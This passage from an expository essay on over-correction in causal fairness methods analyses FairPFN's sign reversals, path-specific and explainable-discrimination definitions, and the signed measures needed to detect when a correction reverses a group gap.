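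That creates a puzzle, because ordinary shrinkage predicts the opposite of what Robertson and colleagues found. Let μ be the average effect in the training datasets. For a true effect b, the shrunken estimate averages rb + (1 − r)μ, so the correction leaves

b − [rb + (1 − r)μ] = (1 − r)(b − μ)

With r at one half and μ at zero, a true effect of 0.4 leaves +0.2. Raising μ to 0.2 over-corrects small effects, so a true effect of 0.1 leaves −0.05, but 0.4 still leaves +0.1. The remaining effect rises with b for any value of μ. If this were all that happened inside FairPFN, the top fifth should have shown under-correction.

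A correction may overshoot because training shrinks the two parts of the prediction effect, the carried effect and the offset, by different amounts. In the hiring example, suppose a model gives 1.5 points for a year of experience instead of two but keeps the offset of −6. Men's three-year lead in experience then produces a carried effect of 4.5, and the prediction effect is −1.5. If the lead were six years and the offset −12, the prediction effect would be −3, so this error grows with the base effect. A method that calculated the offset from its own weight on experience would subtract only 4.5 points in the first case and end at zero. A neural network's design doesn't guarantee that the carried effect and the offset will cancel out.

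Unequal shrinkage cannot explain overshooting in the Direct-Effect datasets, where the carried effect is zero from the start, but a different error could. In many of FairPFN's training datasets, A influenced the features, so a fair prediction needed a negative offset. When the gap between groups is large and data are limited, the network may give these causal models some weight even if A influences no feature. If it attributes a tenth of the gap to experience, it will subtract one point from men's predictions when the base effect is ten and two points when it is twenty.

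This second idea fits one contrast in the results. FairPFN tended towards negative effects in the Direct-Effect datasets but not in the Indirect-Effect ones, where a negative offset is needed. The idea does not explain why FairPFN also overshot in the Fair Unobservable and Fair Additive Noise datasets, where the features do carry A's influence. Both ideas are untested conjectures.

There is evidence from other PFNs that a prior can distort estimates of causal effects. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, studied TabPFN and two PFNs designed to estimate the effects of treatments, CausalPFN and CausalFM. For each model, they drew 512 datasets of 10,000 rows from the kind of synthetic data used in its training. They then compared the true average effect of the treatment with the raw difference between treated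 and untreated people:

Δ = ATE − (E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0])

In this formula, A is the treatment and Δ measures confounding, which occurs when something else influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome. In the synthetic data, Δ was nearly always close to zero. A PFN with such a prior will tend to wrongly attribute the whole raw difference to the treatment.

Melnychuk and colleagues argue that this bias may never disappear, or may fade more slowly than random error, even though more data usually overrides a prior. They also checked whether TabPFN's errors shrank fast enough to guarantee reliable estimates, and the check began to fail above about 5,000 rows. They trace this to poor estimates for people who were almost certain either to get the treatment or not to get it.

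They did not test FairPFN, and the bias they describe could not have caused the over-correction in its synthetic tests, because nothing in those datasets influenced A, so there was no confounding to miss. Their work shows that a PFN's prior can cause lasting errors, but not that those errors grow with the base effect or favour the disadvantaged group.

Other mismatches can also widen or narrow the gap between groups. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) notes that PFN-based models get worse under covariate shift, where the features of new cases are distributed differently from those of past cases. When Liu and colleagues created such a shift in the Adult data, TabPFN's average gap between groups widened. When they removed 70% of the minority students with high test scores from the Law School data, the gap shrank from 19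 points to 15.

### A wrong causal graph

Methods that rely on a user-supplied causal model inherit its mistakes. Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, imagine two professors, Alice and Bob, who each write a causal model for scoring applicants to a doctoral programme. Both models are used to score a woman and a man with the same age, department, marks, work experience and cover letter. Alice's model gives the woman 4.72 and the man 2.72, a difference of 2.0. Bob's gives them 3.34 and 2.84, a difference of 0.5.

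This invented example shows how much the result can depend on the choice of model. If Bob is right and the department subtracts Alice's 2.0 points from every woman's score, women end up 1.5 points behind. If Alice is right and the department subtracts Bob's figure, women stay 1.5 points ahead. Zennaro and Ivanovska do not make this calculation, since their method drops the variables that gender influences instead of subtracting an effect.

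An unmeasured common cause can also make a correction overshoot. Suppose men lead by 13 points in the hiring data. Sex causes ten of these, and the other three arise because the men who apply happen to come from a town with better schools. An analyst who has no data on home towns will attribute all 13 points to sex and subtract them from a true effect of ten, which leaves −3. If the women came from the town with better schools, the raw gap would be seven points, and the correction would leave +3. The error equals the spurious difference, so it need not grow with the base effect.

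FairPFN's tests don't support this explanation. The synthetic datasets contained no common causes of the protected attribute (A) and the outcome, and FairPFN under-corrected when A was itself caused by other variables.

### Turning scores into decisions

Employers and courts often turn a score into a yes or no by applying a cut-off, which can greatly enlarge a small difference. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) give the example of a company that has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones. The company knows nothing else about the applicants, so the best prediction is a score of 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If it hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

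They call the change that a cut-off t makes to a score S the margin complement:

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

The term 1(S ≥ t) is 1 if the score reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise. M is +0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman, a gap of 0.98. Adding the 0.02 gap in scores gives a gap in decisions of 1. The cut-off would enlarge a slight over-correction in the same way. If a fairness method left women with scores of 0.51 and men with scores of 0.49, the company would hire only women.

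A cut-off can also produce an effect on decisions when the average effect on scores is zero. Suppose men and women are equally qualified and the women all score 60, but favouritism raises half the men to 80 and leaves the other half at 60. The base effect is ten points. Subtracting ten points from every man puts half of them at 70 and half at 50, so the average effect on scores is now zero. If the employer interviews everyone above 65, half the men and none of the women get interviews. If the cut-off is 55, half the men and all the women do.

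A correction is more likely to overshoot when the original effect is larger. In a simple example, everyone would score 60 without favouritism, which adds 20 points for half the men. Subtracting the average effect of 10 from every man's score leaves half the men at 70 and half at 50, so cut-offs between 50 and 60 now favour women. If favouritism adds 40 points instead, subtracting the average of 20 leaves half the men at 80 and half at 40, and cut-offs between 40 and 60 favour women.

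Plečko and Bareinboim warn that decisions based on a score can depend on a protected attribute even when the score itself does not. This warning applies to average effects, though. A counterfactually fair score is equally likely to reach a common cut-off whatever the person's protected attribute.

In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, applying a cut-off to risk scores also altered the direct, indirect and spurious effects of race, under an assumed causal graph. A small minority of defendants accounted for the direct part. None of the examples involves a fairness correction, so they show that cut-offs can enlarge an effect but not that cut-offs have caused over-correction.

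### Helping the group that was already ahead

A correction can also start from a mistake about which group is behind. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found two such cases when they studied early-warning systems. Colleges use these systems to predict which students will fail to finish their courses, and advisers contact the flagged students. Colleges usually buy the systems and cannot change the underlying model, so the researchers tested six methods that adjust its predictions afterwards. They built their own model from 168,550 student records at a public college in Ontario and tested the methods on 42,138 of them.

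Before any adjustment, the model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. Two of the methods, as the researchers implemented them, treated the smaller group as disadvantaged, which at this college was the international students.

One of these methods, reject option, changes uncertain predictions near the cut-off in favour of the group assumed to be disadvantaged, and it widened the gap from 16 points to about 21. The other, bias mitigation, changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and widened the gap to 20 points. When McConvey and colleagues instead defined the disadvantaged group as the one with the lower rate of predicted success, reject option narrowed the gap to 8.6 points. Bias mitigation then changed no predictions, because its procedure worked only on a minority group.

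The gap grew in its original direction, so these errors are not over-correction. Someone who assumed that international students had started behind might mistake their lead for an overshoot, so an analyst needs to know the sign of the base effect before judging the result. Who benefited is also debatable, because students the system predicts will succeed get no call from an adviser. Among international students who went on to fail or leave, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77% under bias mitigation.

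Another of the six methods did reverse the gap. Group-balanced conformal prediction, as adapted for the study, sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the model predicts success for about half of the group's members. In practice, the model predicted success for 47.0% of domestic students and 43.6% of international ones. International students went from a 16-point lead to a 3.4-point deficit. With more than 17,000 students in each group, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the study does not explain it.

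The same method shrank two smaller gaps without reversing them. Women's lead over men fell from 10.8 points to 1.5, and the lead of students aged 25 to 35 over younger ones fell from 12.8 to 1.7. Only the largest of the three gaps reversed. That matches the pattern in FairPFN's results, but three comparisons at one college are far too few to establish it, and they measure gaps between groups, not causal effects.

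### Which explanations fit FairPFN?

| Source of error | Does over-correction grow with the true base effect? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional error | Yes, if k is above 1 | Algebra only |
| Noise | Only if the noise grows too | FairPFN's largest errors came mainly from small datasets |
| Selection | It grows with the estimated effect | Algebra only |
| Ordinary shrinkage | No, large effects are under-corrected | Algebra only |
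| Unequal shrinkage, or blending in the wrong causal models | Yes | Conjecture; Melnychuk and colleagues found a different prior-induced bias in other PFNs |
| Wrong graph or confounding | Not necessarily | Invented examples |
| Cut-offs | It can, if the effect varies between people | Plečko and Bareinboim found enlarged effects, but in uncorrected predictions |
| Wrong group | No, the original gap widens | McConvey and colleagues found this under two methods |

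The leading possible explanations for FairPFN's overshoot are therefore a proportional error, noise that grows with the base effect, and a flaw that FairPFN learned from its training data. An experiment could distinguish between them, and most of it would need only the public version of the model.

The first step is to generate new datasets that vary only the strength of A's influence, with the number of rows and the amount of noise held fixed. Each strength needs several hundred datasets. If FairPFN's prediction effect varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.06, an average over 20 datasets has a standard error of 0.013, which could hide a typical overshoot of 0.02. With 400 datasets, the standard error falls to 0.003.

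Researchers should then report the average, with its sign, separately from the spread. A proportional error would make the average fall in a straight line as A's influence grows, and adding rows would not remove it. Pure noise would leave the average at zero, and quadrupling the number of rows would halve the spread. If the overshoot happens because large effects leave too few exceptions within each group, the errors should shrink when researchers add enough rows to supply more exceptions while keeping A's influence the same.

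The second step is to measure the carried effect and the offset separately. Because the researchers would know the equations, they could give FairPFN a person's features as they would be under A = 1 while setting the input for A to 0, then compare its carried effect and offset with those of the ideal fair predictor. Unequal shrinkage would make the carried effect too small for its offset. The Direct-Effect datasets offer the clearest test of the blending idea because the correct offset there is exactly zero, so any consistent negative offset is an error.

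Only the last step requires retraining FairPFN. The new synthetic data would include more examples of strong effects and more cases in which A influences the outcome but none of the features. If the retrained model no longer overshot on the same test datasets, the original training data would be the likely cause.

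## Too much compared with what?

The explanations above are all based on the assumption that the effect should be zero. Many people would choose a different target because they think a protected attribute may legitimately influence a prediction through some variables, such as working hours. In their view, a method that reaches exactly zero has gone too far, even if they accept that the effect was measured correctly.

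People who consider only part of a protected attribute's effect unfair can still use the sign test for over-correction, if they apply it only to that part. For example, a method over-corrects if the unfair part favoured men before the correction and favours women afterwards.

### Explainable and bad differences

Early fairness methods tried to give two groups the same rate of favourable decisions. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) objected in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* that such methods "tend to overshoot" because they treat every difference between the groups as discrimination. In the Adult census data, for example, men work 42.4 hours a week on average and women 36.4. A model that predicted the same average income for both groups would predict a lower income for men than for women who work the same hours.

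Žliobaitė and colleagues split the total difference into an explainable part and a "bad" part:

D_all = P(+ | men) − P(+ | women)

D_expl = Σ [P(e | men) − P(e | women)] × P*(+ | e)

D_bad = D_all − D_expl

The plus sign stands for a favourable decision. The sum runs over the values e of an explanatory attribute, a variable that is correlated with sex but also carries objective information about the outcome. P*(+ | e) is the acceptance rate that people with the value e would have had without bias, which the researchers estimate by averaging the men's and women's rates:

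P*(+ | e) = [P(+ | e, men) + P(+ | e, women)] / 2

These group differences equal causal effects only if nothing else influences both sex and the other variables.

Their main example is a fictitious university with two programmes. A thousand women and a thousand men apply. Most women choose medicine, which is harder to get into, and most men choose computer science. The first row of percentages below comes from the example, and the other two show possible corrections.

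| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted before correction | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 19% | 41% |
| Accepted if only the bad difference goes | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| Accepted if the whole gap closes | 26% | 14% | 46% | 34% | 30% | 30% |

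The total gap is 41 − 19 = 22 points. The unbiased rates are 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science, so the explainable part is

D_expl = (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.20 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.40 = 0.12

That leaves a bad difference of 10 points, which is also men's advantage within each programme.

Suppose the university closes the whole gap by raising women's acceptance rate by 11 points in each programme and lowering men's by 11. Overall, 30% of each sex now get in, so a test of the total gap would show no problem. Within each programme, though, women are 12 points more likely to get in than men. The explainable part is still 12 points, so the bad difference is 0 − 12 = −12. It has changed sign and grown in magnitude. The university admits 600 people under all three sets of rates, so the corrections differ only in who gets a place.

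Closing a total gap always makes the bad difference the negative of the explainable difference. The size of the overshoot therefore depends on how much of the gap was explainable, not on how much discrimination there was at the start. A university that had always accepted 20% of applicants to medicine and 40% to computer science, regardless of sex, would still have a 12-point gap. Closing that gap in the same way would produce exactly the rates in the last row.

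The example resembles real admissions at Berkeley. Žliobaitė and colleagues report that the university admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants in 1973, a smaller gap than the 14 points given by Plečko and Bareinboim. Comparisons within departments showed a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women. Equalising the overall rates would have increased that bias.

A total gap can even favour the group that has lower acceptance rates in every programme. If the sexes swapped programmes in the fictitious university, so that most men applied to medicine, the university would admit 31% of women and 29% of men at the original acceptance rates, although men would still have a ten-point advantage in each programme. Closing this two-point gap would mean helping men, which would increase their advantage in each programme to 12 points. Žliobaitė and colleagues found the same reversal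 in simulated data when few women applied to the more competitive programme.

The size of the explainable part also depends on how the unbiased rates are estimated. If an analyst used the share of all applicants that each programme accepted, 17% in medicine and 43% in computer science, the explainable part would be 15.6 points and the bad part only 6.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this choice because medicine's rate is low partly due to the university's discrimination against women, who make up most of medicine's applicants. Using that rate for everyone would shift the discrimination from sex to programme. Their simple average, however, assumes that bias helped roughly as many men over the threshold as it kept women below it.

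### Results on census data

Žliobaitė and colleagues tested two existing correction methods, which they call global, against their own local versions. Global "massaging" changes the training labels of narrowly rejected women to "accepted" and those of narrowly accepted men to "rejected", until both sexes have the same overall acceptance rate. Global "preferential sampling" keeps the labels but deletes some borderline cases and duplicates others. The local versions make these changes separately for each value of the explanatory attribute, until both sexes have the rate P*.

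The researchers trained decision trees on the corrected data and measured the bad difference in their predictions. They used 15,696 people from Adult and 60,420 from the 2001 Dutch census, where the task was to predict whether someone had a high-income profession. They used each of the other attributes in turn as the explanation.

On Adult, global massaging brought the total difference to zero, as intended, but it reversed the bad difference when marital status was the explanation. The bad difference also reversed, by a smaller amount, with working hours and age. On the Dutch data, both global methods over-corrected when education level was the explanation.

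The local methods brought the bad difference on Adult close to zero, except when massaging used the relationship attribute as the explanation. They did less well on the Dutch data, where sex was not strongly correlated with any other attribute. Accuracy fell by at most 5%, but it was measured against the original, discriminatory labels, so some of that loss may come from no longer reproducing discrimination.

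An analyst may want to allow for several explanations at once, such as hours and experience. To do this, the researchers sorted people in the Adult dataset into 5 to 16 groups with similar characteristics, leaving out attributes very closely tied to sex. The global methods over-corrected again, and the local ones removed the bad difference.

Whether a result counts as a reversal depends on what someone accepts as an explanation. The global methods overshot most when the explanation was marital status or relationship, but relationship includes the values "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex. Waller and colleagues say that relationship should not count as an explanation for pay, whereas working hours could. Someone who agrees would not regard the largest reversals as reversals, although the predictions are the same. Žliobaitė and colleagues accept that data cannot settle what counts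 as an explanation and leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field.

Their distinction has spread. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) lists explainable and unexplainable discrimination as separate types and repeats the warning that ignoring the explainable part can produce reverse discrimination that is just as harmful.

### Correcting data that contain no discrimination

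Grabowicz and colleagues tested what several fairness methods do when there is no discrimination to remove. In what they call Scenario B, each simulated person has a protected attribute and two other features, X₁ and X₂. Only X₂ affects the outcome:

P(Y = 1) = σ(X₂ + 1)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. X₂ has a correlation of 0.5 with the protected attribute, so one group gets more favourable outcomes. X₁ has no effect on the outcome, but the researchers increased its correlation with the protected attribute from 0 to 1 to see how this affected the methods.

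Reweighing and calibrated equalized odds cancelled some of the difference that came from X₂ by giving the protected attribute a direct influence. Reweighing gives some training cases more weight so that group and outcome are no longer related, and calibrated equalized odds adjusts finished predictions to bring the groups' error rates closer together. Both methods predicted less accurately than one that Grabowicz and colleagues designed to leave the influence of X₂ alone.

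Exponentiated gradient reduction, one of the methods Robertson and colleagues compared with FairPFN, made a different mistake. It gave X₁ more weight as X₁ became more closely correlated with the protected attribute, even though X₁ was irrelevant to the outcome. Using X₁ as a stand-in for the protected attribute allowed the model to keep using X₂ while still meeting its fairness constraint. Corrections like this can hurt members of the group they are supposed to help. Grabowicz and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that some constraints could count against women who have short hair or can program, because both features are more common among men.

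Whether Scenario B shows over-correction depends on why X₂ is correlated with the protected attribute, which the researchers deliberately left open. If the attribute influences X₂, there is a base effect, and a method that brings the total effect to zero removes exactly that effect. If something else caused the correlation, the base effect is zero, and the correction creates an effect. Grabowicz and colleagues speak of reverse discrimination because X₂ may be a fair reason for the difference.

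### Fair and unfair paths

The disagreement is about which causal paths from the protected attribute to the prediction a method should block. The definition by Kusner and colleagues blocks all of them. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, require only that changing the attribute along the unfair paths would not have changed a person's prediction. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) calls this kind of rule a generalisation of counterfactual fairness. *PC-Fairness* (2019) shows that several earlier causal definitions are special cases of a single formula and differ in the paths they cover and the people they apply to.

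In the hiring example, an employer who considers experience a fair reason would remove only the recruiters' bonus and leave an effect of +6. To that employer, the counterfactually fair score looks like an over-correction. Without the unrecorded ability term, the score is 60 + 2N, where N is the part of a person's experience that sex does not account for. Since N = Experience − 5 − 3A, the employer can also write it as

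Score = 50 + 2 × Experience − 6A

If a man and a woman both have eight years of experience, the man gets 60 points and the woman gets 66. A supporter of counterfactual fairness will consider this correct, because eight years is average for a man but three years above average for a woman. Someone who thinks equal experience deserves equal credit will say the man has lost six points for being a man. The recruiters' direct effect of +4 for being a man has become −6, although the total effect is zero.

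Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, require the effect along each unfair path to be zero, so one path's effect cannot cancel another's. If both paths are unfair and the employer uses a linear formula with only sex and experience as inputs, both weights must be zero and every applicant gets the same score. This avoids a reversal on any path, but it also discards what the employer could learn about individual applicants from their experience.

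### Business necessity

The legal idea behind fair paths is business necessity. American law may allow an employer to use a criterion correlated with a protected attribute if the criterion is relevant to the job. Disparate impact law covers rules that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a group, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that this law prohibits only unjustified disparities.

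Plečko and Bareinboim treat business necessity as a causal concept, because anyone who invokes it has to say which mechanism produced a gap. In their account, the minimum requirement is that the protected attribute has no direct effect, and the strictest is that it has no effect by any route. Where a case falls between the two depends on what the business may legitimately use.

Allowing a path does not settle how much influence may pass along it. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that a fair path can become a channel for discrimination if its influence has no limit. In the hiring example, the influence through experience rose from six points to nine when the employer deleted the column for sex.

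Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, propose an exact limit. Along a path that business necessity covers, the protected attribute should affect the prediction by as much as it affects the recorded outcome:

effect on prediction along the path = effect on outcome along the path

In the hiring example, the path through experience should therefore carry six points. Nine would be too many, and three would mean the correction had removed part of a legitimate difference. Under this rule, the target for each path is zero if the path is unfair and the effect found in the data if it is fair.

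The rule also connects two popular goals that usually conflict. If no path is fair, it leads to statistical parity, in which both groups have the same rate of favourable predictions. If all paths are fair, it leads to predictive parity, in which people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome regardless of their group. If only some paths are fair, the goal lies between these two.

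People don't always object when a prediction falls short of such a target. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that allows indirect and spurious effects of race on COMPAS risk scores but forbids direct ones. In the data, the indirect effect on the scores was smaller than the indirect effect on reoffending. This fails the matching rule, but they say it is not a concerning violation. They object to the direct effect, which the court forbids. COMPAS had not gone through a fairness correction, so this is not a case of over-correction, but it shows that the same rule can be enforced more strictly against too much influence than against too little.

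Anyone who uses a cut-off also has to decide whether it may add to the effect along a fair path. Plečko and Bareinboim call the standard that forbids this weak business necessity, and the one that allows it strong business necessity. In their example, a cut-off widened a two-point gap to 100 points. Strong necessity permits the extra 98 points, while weak necessity rules them out even if the original two are legitimate.

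### Does counterfactual fairness forbid relevant differences?

Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, argues that requiring an effect of zero is too strict. He imagines a transport department that measures people's driving ability, predicts their accident rates and uses the predictions to decide who gets a driving licence. A severe visual impairment is a disability, so it is a protected attribute, and it reduces driving ability. The predictions therefore violate counterfactual fairness. Yet it seems fair to take driving ability into account, even when poor eyesight is what reduces it.

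Beigang draws on the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's account of discrimination, in which treating people differently is not always wrong. It is wrong when it fails to respect someone as a person, for example by ignoring evidence of the choices they have made. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of his religion, despite a secure job and good references, makes this mistake. Beigang concludes that a protected attribute may influence a prediction only as far as it is actually relevant. He calls the resulting condition causal relevance fairness:

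effect of A on the prediction ≤ effect of A on the outcome

If the attribute has no effect on the outcome, it must not have an unfavourable effect on the prediction, as under counterfactual fairness. Beigang believes that the best-known cases of discrimination are of this kind, which would explain why counterfactual fairness usually seems right.

Beigang's example is a convincing argument against blocking every path in every setting, but his condition cannot identify over-correction. For people with an impairment, it limits how much the impairment may raise their predicted accident rate but sets no lower limit. A model that ignored the impairment would pass, which Beigang accepts as a possible form of affirmative action. A model that predicted fewer accidents for visually impaired drivers than for everyone else would also pass. Plečko and Bareinboim's matching rule would reject both models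 if the path through driving ability is fair.

A second weakness is that an attribute can be relevant because other people discriminate. Kusner and colleagues describe a bank that lends to business owners. If customers avoid businesses owned by women, those businesses will fail more often, and sex will have a real effect on repayment. Causal relevance fairness would then let the bank predict more defaults among women. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that banks may find it unfair to have to ignore real differences in success, but reply that fairer lending could help more women's businesses succeed and so weaken the discrimination over time.

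### When the explanation is itself unfair

The main objection to leaving explainable differences alone is that job choice, salary and test scores may already reflect discrimination. A method that preserves their influence would then preserve that discrimination too.

Žliobaitė and colleagues avoid this problem by explicitly assuming that all the bad discrimination in the historical data is direct, with none hidden in other attributes. In the admissions example, they also assume that test scores do not depend on sex.

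The numbers change considerably without the first assumption. Suppose that half of the difference in programme choice exists because schools steered girls away from computer science. Then only six of the 22 points are explainable, and 16 are bad. A university that removes ten points, as the original analysis recommends, leaves a gap of 12 points, six more than is explainable. Closing the whole gap still over-corrects, but by six points instead of 12.

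Grabowicz and colleagues discuss a similar case in lending. A high salary is normally a good reason to offer an applicant a lower interest rate, but salary may reflect both skills and racial discrimination by employers. They say the bank should first estimate what the salary would have been without discrimination and then use that estimate. If the bank skips that step, it discriminates indirectly, even if its own model treats applicants with the same salary equally.

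The Berkeley case shows how hard it can be to classify a mediator. Kusner and colleagues judge the difference in admissions acceptable if women freely chose more competitive courses, whatever cultural background shaped that choice. They developed their own method mainly for problems in which many mediators are unfairly affected. Plečko and Bareinboim add that society may be to blame for giving women the wrong incentives even if the university did not discriminate. So people who agree that a difference is unjust may still disagree about whether the university has to correct it.

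Chiappa and Gillam offer a way to calculate the consequences of such judgements. Suppose that two of the three years by which men lead in experience exist because earlier employers passed women over, and the third because women chose to take more career breaks. In a linear model, the effect along the unfair paths is

unfair effect = d + a × (m + k × l)

In this formula, d is the recruiters' bonus of four points, a is the two years that women lost to earlier discrimination, and m is the two points that each of those years is worth. The product k × l covers knock-on effects. Each lost year adds k years of career breaks, and each year of breaks subtracts l points, where l is also two.

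If the breaks have nothing to do with earlier discrimination, k is zero and the unfair effect is 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 points, and the remaining two points are fair. But women who have been passed over may take longer breaks because they have less to lose. If every lost year leads to half a year of breaks, discrimination accounts for the whole third year too, and the unfair effect is 4 + 2 × (2 + 0.5 × 2) = 10 points, which leaves no fair part. The data on sex, total experience and scores are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which target is right.

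The reply means that anyone who accuses a method of over-correction needs evidence about where the explanatory variable came from. Žliobaitė and colleagues' formula provides only part of that evidence, because it measures how much of a gap the variable accounts for. The reply does not prove that zero is always the correct target, since some differences in choice or ability may be fair.

### One predictor, three targets

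Suppose that the employer in the hiring example subtracts eight points from every man's score. On average women score 60 and men 62, so the prediction effect is +2. The verdict on this correction depends on how much of men's lead in experience counts as fair:

| Fair part of men's three-year lead | Unfair part of the base effect | Effect that should remain | Unfair effect after subtracting 8 | Verdict |
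|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three years | 4 | +6 | −4 | Over-correction |
| One year | 8 | +2 | 0 | Exact |
| None | 10 | 0 | +2 | Under-correction |

The total-effect definition of over-correction corresponds to the last row. FairPFN also targets the total effect, so even if it worked perfectly, someone who considers some of the paths fair would say it removed too much.

Under all three views, a total effect that has changed sign has usually been over-corrected. An effect of −3, for example, is below +6, +2 and zero, so it is an over-correction on every row. The sign reversals that Robertson and colleagues report are therefore harder to dispute than a complaint that a method should have stopped short of zero.

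There is an exception when fair and unfair paths favour different groups. If an unfair path gives men ten points and a fair path gives women five, the base effect is +5. Removing only the unfair advantage reverses the total effect to −5. This cannot explain FairPFN's negative effects in the Direct-Effect datasets, where the protected attribute affects the outcome through only one path.

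## How can over-correction be measured?

Over-correction is a change of sign whatever target an evaluator chooses, so measuring it requires signed values. Many published summaries omit the sign, and even signed averages can hide a reversal.

### What common summaries show and hide

Suppose that researchers try three fairness methods on the same four datasets, all with a positive base effect:

| Method | Prediction effects in the four datasets | Mean signed effect | Mean absolute effect | Datasets reversed |
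|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes too little | +0.04, +0.04, +0.04, +0.04 | +0.04 | 0.04 | 0 of 4 |
| Removes too much | −0.04, −0.04, −0.04, −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 4 of 4 |
| Erratic | +0.04, +0.04, −0.04, −0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 2 of 4 |

The absolute ATE measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so these three methods score equally when it is averaged over datasets. The mean signed effect distinguishes the method that removes too little from the one that removes too much, but the erratic method gets a perfect score of zero because its positive and negative effects cancel.

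A box plot draws the median, the middle half of the results and the outliers, so it would reveal the erratic method's spread and keep the signs. It still doesn't show which base effect belongs to which result. If some datasets favoured men at the start and others favoured women, a prediction effect of −0.04 could be over-correction in one dataset and under-correction in another. An evaluator can fix this before pooling the results:

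aligned effect = sign(base effect) × prediction effect

A negative aligned effect always means over-correction. Robertson and colleagues published mean absolute effects and signed box plots for FairPFN, but the over-correction became apparent only in the figure that sorted datasets by base effect.

### Errors that cancel between people

The same cancellation can happen inside a single dataset. Models that predict probabilities often add up evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Log-odds of 0, 3 and 6 correspond to probabilities of 0.500, 0.953 and 0.998. Suppose that being in group A = 1 adds three units of log-odds for everyone. It takes a borderline applicant from 0 to 3 and a strong applicant from 3 to 6. The average effect on their probabilities is about 0.25, and a fairness method subtracts that from both applicants' predictions when A = 1:

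| | Prediction, A = 0 | Prediction, A = 1 | Effect | Corrected prediction, A = 1 | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline applicant | 0.500 | 0.953 | +0.45 | 0.704 | +0.20 |
| Strong applicant | 0.953 | 0.998 | +0.045 | 0.749 | −0.20 |

The ATE is now zero, but the method has under-corrected the borderline applicant and over-corrected the strong one, who would do much better as a member of the originally disfavoured group. No single percentage-point correction would remove the effect for both applicants, whereas subtracting three units of log-odds would have removed both effects exactly.

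Real effects can also differ in direction between people. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, estimated how a woman's chance of a high COMPAS risk score would change if she were a man. They give 95% intervals:

| Current charge | Two or fewer prior charges | More than two prior charges |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | +0.08 to +0.47 | −0.36 to +0.07 |
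| Felony | −0.06 to +0.31 | −0.41 to −0.02 |

Two of the intervals exclude zero, one above it and one below. These scores are uncorrected, but averaging over all women would hide much of the effect of sex on the scores.

Looking at individuals avoids the problem if the evaluator keeps the sign. For each person i, the signed individual effect is

dᵢ = Ŷᵢ(A←1) − Ŷᵢ(A←0)

The order of subtraction matters. Some evaluators subtract each person's counterfactual prediction from their actual one. If a model adds three points for being a man, the difference is +3 for every man and −3 for every woman. With equal numbers of men and women, the average is zero, even though the model favours men in every case.

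Common individual measures discard the direction. Robertson and colleagues report the absolute value of dᵢ. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, define counterfactual unfairness as the probability that a person's predicted decision changes when A changes. For yes-or-no decisions, two shares contain all the information that this measure and the ATE provide:

ATE = (share accepted only if A = 1) − (share accepted only if A = 0)

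counterfactual unfairness = (share accepted only if A = 1) + (share accepted only if A = 0)

If 12% of applicants would get an interview only as men and 10% only as women, the ATE is +2 percentage points and the counterfactual unfairness is 22%. Reporting the 12% and the 10% separately takes no extra effort and shows both which sex is favored overall and that the opposing effects partly cancel in the ATE.

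A single signed score per model can also mislead. Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* describes an Amazon software package that computes causal fairness measures. For a model predicting law students' grades, the individual counterfactual score for race is 0.001, and Mahajan concludes that the model is counterfactually fair. Yet the average predicted grade is 0.978 higher for White students than for Black students, and the same analysis attributes the whole gap to direct and indirect effects of race. The paper gives no uncertainty interval for either number. Mahajan interprets the contrast as showing that fairness can differ between individuals and groups. But if the score is an average of individual changes, it should be about as large as the total effect, so one of the two numbers is probably wrong or measures something else.

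### A reporting procedure

An evaluator could avoid most of these problems in five steps:

1. State the target effect, which group has A = 1, and whether a higher prediction is good for the person.
2. Report the signed prediction effect with an interval, alongside any absolute measure.
3. Plot the prediction effect against the base effect, with one point per dataset. Perfect correction puts every point on the horizontal line at zero, and no correction puts them on the diagonal. Over-corrected datasets lie below zero on the right of the plot or above zero on the left.
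4. Report the share of datasets, and where possible the share of people, whose effect has changed sign. The sizes belong beside the shares, because an unbiased but noisy method will reverse about half of all datasets by tiny amounts.
5. Repeat the analysis on final decisions if anyone will apply a cut-off.

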